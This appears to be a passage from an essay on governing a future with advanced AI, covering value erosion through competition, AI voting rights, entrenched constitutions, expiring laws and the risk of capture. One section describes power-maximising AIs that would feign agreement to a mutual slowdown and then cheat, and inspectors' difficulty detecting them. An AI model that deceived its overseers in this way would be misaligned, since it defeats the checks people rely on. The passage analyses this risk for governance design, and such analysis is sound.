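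A strike by the owners of AIs would also be much weaker than a strike by workers, because a government could seize a data centre and keep the machines running, but can't easily do the work of a million striking miners. Expropriating a dominant AI company, as proposed, would make this worse, because the government would own the country's main source of income and need hardly anyone to run it. It would then resemble Beblawi's Gulf state, even if the income came from inside the country. Goldstein and Salib recognise that politics might be very different if the government owned a single dominant AGI, but they don't show that voters would keep control of it. They also say little in their replies about culture, where people with plenty of money might still adopt whatever beliefs AI systems were best at spreading.

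### Whether divided power stops erosion

A democracy can do much of what Bostrom wanted a world authority to do within its own borders. It can tax outsourcing, subsidise whole minds and give displaced workers an income. But a country that does this alone falls behind neighbours that don't, as in the earlier example of the tax on rivals. Democratic government doesn't remove that pressure. Removing it would require an agreement with the neighbours or a strong defence.

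Markets also depend on selection. Goldstein and Salib value them partly because firms that innovate replace firms that stagnate. This isn't a problem as long as voters can change the markets' rules, but it becomes one if the competition changes what voters want, or if governments become too afraid of falling behind to change the rules. Markets would then still satisfy people's preferences efficiently, including any that competition had created.

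Divided power is therefore better at avoiding lock-in than at stopping erosion. In terms of the break-even rule, a democracy surrounded by competitors has a low chance of locking in flawed values, but it may also have a low chance of success. Making defence easy would improve its chance of success, but would also protect any neighbouring dictatorship.

### Rules that voters can't change

Even a secure democracy would have to decide who may vote. Raising a new human voter takes about 18 years, and parents have little control over how the child will vote. Copying an AI is much cheaper, and its makers can shape its political preferences. If every AI had a vote, someone with enough computing power could match an electorate of 100 million people by running 100 million copies. Elections would go to whoever could afford the most computers, so competition would still erode values.

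Goldstein and Salib suggest several ways to prevent this. A country could deny the vote to AIs that merely carry out a particular person's wishes, since they would duplicate that person's vote. It could cap the share of votes held by AIs with preferences of their own, or limit how fast AIs reproduce. It could also require new AIs to vary at random in their political views, or to hold basic liberal values. Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would probably have to be in a constitution, so that ordinary majorities couldn't change them.

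Putting these rules in a constitution limits the error correction that was supposed to be democracy's advantage. Suppose a constitution gives AIs 20 per cent of the votes, and they later make up 99 per cent of the population. If they turn out to be conscious, the cap could be a serious injustice, but the human voters with the power to remove it would lose most of their influence by doing so. Goldstein and Salib say the best rule depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally, but the country might have to choose before anyone knows. Requiring every new AI to hold liberal values raises the same difficulty as Bostrom's plan to give space colonists a desire to obey the law, because both make the system more stable by leaving fewer of its members able to reject it.

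It may be possible to agree on such rules in advance. Goldstein and Salib argue that all sides should prefer rules against manipulating elections if manipulation is costly, has uncertain results and could destroy the benefits of democracy. This argument is persuasive as long as nobody knows who would win a race to create voters. Once one company or party has far more computing power than the others, it has much less reason to agree, so a democracy would need to adopt the rules before that happens.

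## Designing limits into a remedy

A democracy that wants rules against manufactured voters has to decide exactly what to forbid, who enforces the ban, how later voters can change it and whether it expires. Any other remedy requires the same decisions, and most choices reduce the risk that competition erodes values but increase the risk of locking in the wrong ones, or the reverse.

### What to restrict

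After Carlsmith's talk, a listener proposed that people agree to allow all values except valuing growth for its own sake. Few people would lose anything, and no authority would have to rank the remaining values. Carlsmith agreed that such a narrow ban would help if the danger is equally narrow. But he thought its supporters should first check for other ways good values can lose, such as by making people reluctant to lie. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. A list of dangerous values drawn up on Earth might therefore be wrong for interstellar space.

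Inspectors would also have trouble recognising a power-maximiser. The patient altruists described earlier save nearly everything and expand wherever they can, so until they start spending, their accounts look much the same as a power-maximiser's. An inspector could offer both a mutual slowdown, which the altruist should welcome and the power-maximiser should refuse. But once refusing leads to a ban, a clever power-maximiser will accept and then cheat.

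Reading an AI's goals directly might work better, if anyone learns how to do it reliably. Even then, if power-maximisers are rare, most of the AIs a test flags can be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 AI in 10,000 is a power-maximiser and a test classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. In a population of a million AIs, the test would flag 99 of the 100 power-maximisers and miss one. It would also wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so about 99 per cent of the flagged AIs would be harmless.

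Some things that spread have no goals for an inspector to find. A commenter on the talk pointed out that people use "values" to mean both an agent's goals and the strategies that help something survive and multiply. A self-copying program could take over an economy through such strategies without having any goals.

Another listener observed that real competitors would probably be half-locusts, and Carlsmith answered that the same kinds of limit must apply to the whole gradient. That makes it hard to keep a ban narrow. Suppose everyone earns 4 per cent a year and the law forbids anyone to reinvest more than 95 per cent of it (again, invented figures). People who reinvest up to the limit grow their wealth at 3.8 per cent a year, while those who reinvest half grow theirs at 2 per cent. If the first group starts with 1 per cent of all wealth, it catches up with the second in about 255 years.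 Lowering the limit to 60 per cent would extend this to about 1,150 years, but the law would then restrain many ordinary savers and all the patient altruists.

Limits on conduct at least don't require anyone to know what others think or want. MacAskill suggests several in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). A treaty could restrict how many objects anyone sends into orbit, or the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system. New space laws could require international agreement for any journey beyond the solar system, except for verified scientific missions. He thinks such a clause could be added without much resistance. On Earth, governments could limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, which outsiders can observe more easily than changes in software.

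He also suggests "if... then" agreements, which would take effect only once a condition had been met, such as an intelligence explosion beginning or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the Earth's. Governments may find it easier to accept limits that don't bind them yet. But somebody has to declare that the condition has been met, and by then the country in the lead will have the most reason to deny it. The size of the space economy is a better trigger in this respect because it is harder to dispute than whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

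These limits would slow a race for resources but do little about the gradual erosion of values in everyday life.

### Who enforces it

MacAskill argues that if AI improves quickly enough, whoever controls superintelligence might become something like a world government without intending to. The AI project's governing board would probably have the final say on what the AI obeys, including where its constitution is unclear or needs changing. The same few people would then write the rules, interpret them and control their enforcement.

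He would prefer a project run by several countries, or a single-country project with power spread widely within it. Other countries have some bargaining power to insist on this, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain, and new chip factories take a long time to build. But that power would last only until the leader could do without them, so they would have to secure a share of control early.

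Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, contains a useful model for dividing control over force. Declaring a "state of tension", which activates certain defence laws, requires a two-thirds vote, but the Bundestag can cancel measures taken under those laws at any time. The government may use soldiers against armed insurgents in some emergencies, but must stop if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, demands it. A government whose bills the Bundestag keeps rejecting can sometimes pass them through the Bundesrat alone. That power expires after six months, can't be renewed under the same chancellor, and can't be used to amend the constitution.

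Powers that are easier to stop than to start would suit a remedy's inspectors and police, so designers could allow any of several bodies to halt a particular search or attack. A violator could then gain time by winning over just one of those bodies, though. But the ban itself needs to be hard to repeal, because otherwise a coalition that wanted to resume the race could end the ban with one vote.

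### How people can change it

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts that a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. People can keep exploring different ways of life only if no faction is allowed to abolish free speech or close the borders once it is winning. He compares this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society may have to restrain those who would end toleration.

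The German Basic Law replaced a weaker constitution that a dictator had used to come to power. A two-thirds vote in each chamber can change most of its text, but Article 79(3) forbids amending away the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also forbids abolishing the division of the country into states or the states' part in making laws. Most of these limits protect people's ability to notice mistakes and correct them. Protecting the federal structure is more debatable, though it does keep power divided. The protection isn't absolute, because Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution.

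The American framers protected the bargain that gave each state an equal vote in the Senate. As GPO's *Article V, Amending the Constitution* (2022) explains, amendments normally need two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention called by two-thirds of the states, and then approval by three-quarters of the states. But no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had feared that three-quarters of the states might combine against a small one, and the delegates accepted the clause without debate. The largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest in the 1790 census and nearly 70 times as many in 2020, but each still had two senators. Some scholars have asked whether Americans could repeal the protection first and then change the Senate, but GPO considers this contrary to the plain words of the article.

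Their other protected bargain was about slavery. Southern delegates wanted to keep Congress from restricting the import of slaves, and the convention made that protection unamendable until 1808. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*, Congress passed a ban in March 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. But slavery continued, and Prologue Magazine describes this protection as one of five provisions that favoured the slave states. Another, the three-fifths clause, had no end date. It counted three-fifths of the slaves when allotting seats in the House, which gave those states extra votes there and in choosing presidents. An expiry date on one bad rule does much less good if other rules keep the people who benefit from it in power.

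It seems sensible to entrench only what people would need to find and fix their other mistakes, such as free inquiry, fair elections and the right to leave. A particular tax on outsourcing doesn't meet that standard. Whether to entrench a ban on power-maximisers is less clear. The ban protects everyone else's ability to choose, but Carlsmith allows that a world of such minds might contain more of value than people expect, and an unamendable ban would rule out that world before anyone knew whether it would. That uncertainty is a reason to make the ban hard but not impossible to amend.

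Rules that are too hard to amend can also end up being discarded altogether. The Articles of Confederation required every state to approve an amendment, and attempts to let Congress tax imports failed. Americans eventually replaced the Articles entirely. George Mason told the Constitutional Convention that it was better to provide a regular way to make amendments than to trust "to chance and violence".

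Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions since 1789 typically lasted about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, were more detailed, and had involved more groups in their making. These comparisons are between countries that also differ in many other ways. Still, a remedy meant to hold off the rivals in the earlier example for 460 years would have to last about 24 times as long as a typical constitution.

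Rigid constitutions tend to be short-lived, partly because people who can't amend them overthrow them. Loyal AI enforcers could prevent such overthrows. A designer therefore can't assume that an inflexible rule will break before it does lasting harm, even though such rules usually have in the past.

### When it ends

In his later *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years because, he argued, the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill thinks expiry dates make most sense where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AIs and the ownership of space.

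Time limits can also make an agreement easier to reach. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They opened talks on permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States.

A law that expires after 20 years could last far too long if AI compresses centuries of change into a decade. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If legislators allowed 20 years' worth at the current rate, and the world's computing grew tenfold every year (an illustrative figure), the law would expire after about 20 months. But whoever owned the most computers could bring the date forward by running them harder.

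An expiry date is also little use if the decision changes who will be there to reconsider it. If a country gives AIs the vote for 20 years, the AIs will vote on whether to continue. A temporary licence to settle other stars expires long after the ships are out of reach. Temporary rules on subjects like these also need to pause any step that can't be undone.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 began as a temporary commitment and became permanent. Five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. After 25 years, a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), 111 countries sponsored the proposal for an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. Malaysia's delegate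 objected that this gave the nuclear powers a "carte blanche". He preferred repeated 25-year terms, so that members could keep judging whether the nuclear powers had kept their promise, and he believed that a secret ballot would have produced a different result.

The countries that gave up the expiry date got a package in return that included disarmament goals and a stronger review conference every five years (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". The accountability has been weak. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the 2026 review deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 reviews also deadlocked over regional disputes. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation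 and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

The permanent extension doesn't explain all of this. In 1995, Malaysia's delegate put the nuclear powers' stockpiles at about 41,000 warheads. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 for January 2025, about 70 per cent lower. Permanence also kept the treaty in force through three failed reviews in a row, though experts quoted in the article think it has lost legitimacy. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian arsenals, had an end date and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Malaysia's rolling terms would have given the non-nuclear countries more leverage, but they would also have exposed the NPT to the risk of expiring.

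### The renewal problem

Each renewal gives somebody an opportunity to capture the arrangement, meaning to gain control of it for their own purposes. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent each time, independently (the figures in this part are all illustrative). The chance of at least one capture in 20 renewals is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The same arithmetic applies to a 5 per cent chance that members fail to agree and protection lapses. If every renewal carries both risks, the chance of avoiding both at all 20 renewals is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

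Longer terms mean fewer renewals. The table shows the effect over 500 years.

| Length of term | Renewals | Chance of at least one capture | Longest wait to reconsider a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 100 | 99% | 5 years |
| 25 years | 20 | 64% | 25 years |
| 50 years | 10 | 40% | 50 years |
| 100 years | 5 | 23% | 100 years |
| 250 years | 2 | 10% | 250 years |

The third column also gives the chance of at least one lapse, so on these assumptions longer terms reduce the risks of both capture and lapse, though people have to live with a mistake for longer. But a longer term is also more worth capturing. If doubling its length doubles the effort people put into capturing it, and so doubles the risk at each renewal, the chance of capture over 500 years stays at about two-thirds whether terms last 25, 50 or 100 years.

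Another way to protect a renewal is to require two votes, one before an election and one after it. Maryland's constitution of 1776, which GPO cites, required this for the legislature to amend it. If a faction trying to capture the arrangement has an independent 5 per cent chance of winning each vote, its chance of success at each renewal falls from 5 to 0.25 per cent, and its chance over 20 renewals is about 5 per cent. But the arrangement's supporters must also agree twice. If they fail to agree at 5 per cent of votes, the chance of at least one lapse in 20 renewals rises from 64 per cent with one vote to 87 per cent with two. The real risk of capture would also be higher than calculated here, because a faction strong enough to win the first vote will often win the election too.

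The harm from a capture depends largely on whether people can reverse it. If the captor cancels all later renewals, the capture is permanent. If each later renewal offers an even chance of removing the captor, captors will control the arrangement only about 9 per cent of the time in the long run, even though at least one capture is likely. Designers might therefore do more good by protecting the next renewal than by trying to perfect the current one. For example, an outside body could call the vote so that the people in charge can't postpone it.

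Similarly, if protection lapsed for ten years, a 99 to 1 advantage would shrink to about 90 to 1 at the one-point gap in growth rates used earlier, and a restored remedy could still work. But in that time a rival could launch ships to other galaxies, and nobody could call them back. To allow for this, designers could have the enforcers' special powers end at once if a renewal fails, but keep the ban on irreversible steps for another term under ordinary law.

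For the chance of capture to stay below 10 per cent over 20 renewals, the risk at each renewal would have to be about 0.5 per cent. The risk could start higher if it kept falling, as in lock-in escape velocity. If it began at 5 per cent and halved at each renewal, the total chance of capture would stay just under 10 per cent however many renewals followed.

### Warning signs

Regular reviews help only if the reviewers know what signs to look for. Each sign has possible innocent explanations, so one alone wouldn't prove much.

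| What an observer could see | What it may indicate | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials postpone a scheduled review or vote | Capture | A real emergency, if they set a new date at once |
| Enforcers punish critics and newcomers more than powerful members | Capture | Newcomers may break more rules |
| One person or company gains sole control of the AIs that enforce the rules | Capture | A supplier may have failed and need replacing |
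| People find it harder to leave or to publish criticism | Capture | A short quarantine or a wartime restriction |
| The groups that spend least on anything except growth keep gaining ground | Renewed erosion | They may be recovering from a bad period |
| Members ask for exemptions so that they can keep up with rivals | Renewed erosion | Someone may have drafted the rule badly |
| People give up things they say they value and blame competition for it | Renewed erosion | They may have other reasons that they don't admit |
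| Work moves to places that inspectors can't reach | Renewed erosion | Energy or land may be cheaper there |

Some of these figures would be slow to reveal erosion. With the one-point gap in growth rates, a rival group takes about 70 years to go from 1 per cent of all wealth to 2 per cent, and reviewers would find it with less than 1.3 per cent after 25 years. They would do better to measure growth rates directly and ask what the faster groups have given up.

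Satisfaction surveys, like elections, could miss erosion because people's standards may have changed too. Reviewers could compare people's answers with what earlier generations said they wanted, or with the answers of communities that had competed less. They would still need to judge whether a difference showed erosion, since people may have dropped an old value for a good reason.

Members should agree on the response to each warning sign before it appears, because anyone who captured the system would have a say in what counted as proof. For instance, a missed review could automatically suspend the enforcers' right to seize property. Outsiders would also need to collect the figures themselves, and members should treat any loss of outsiders' access as another warning sign.
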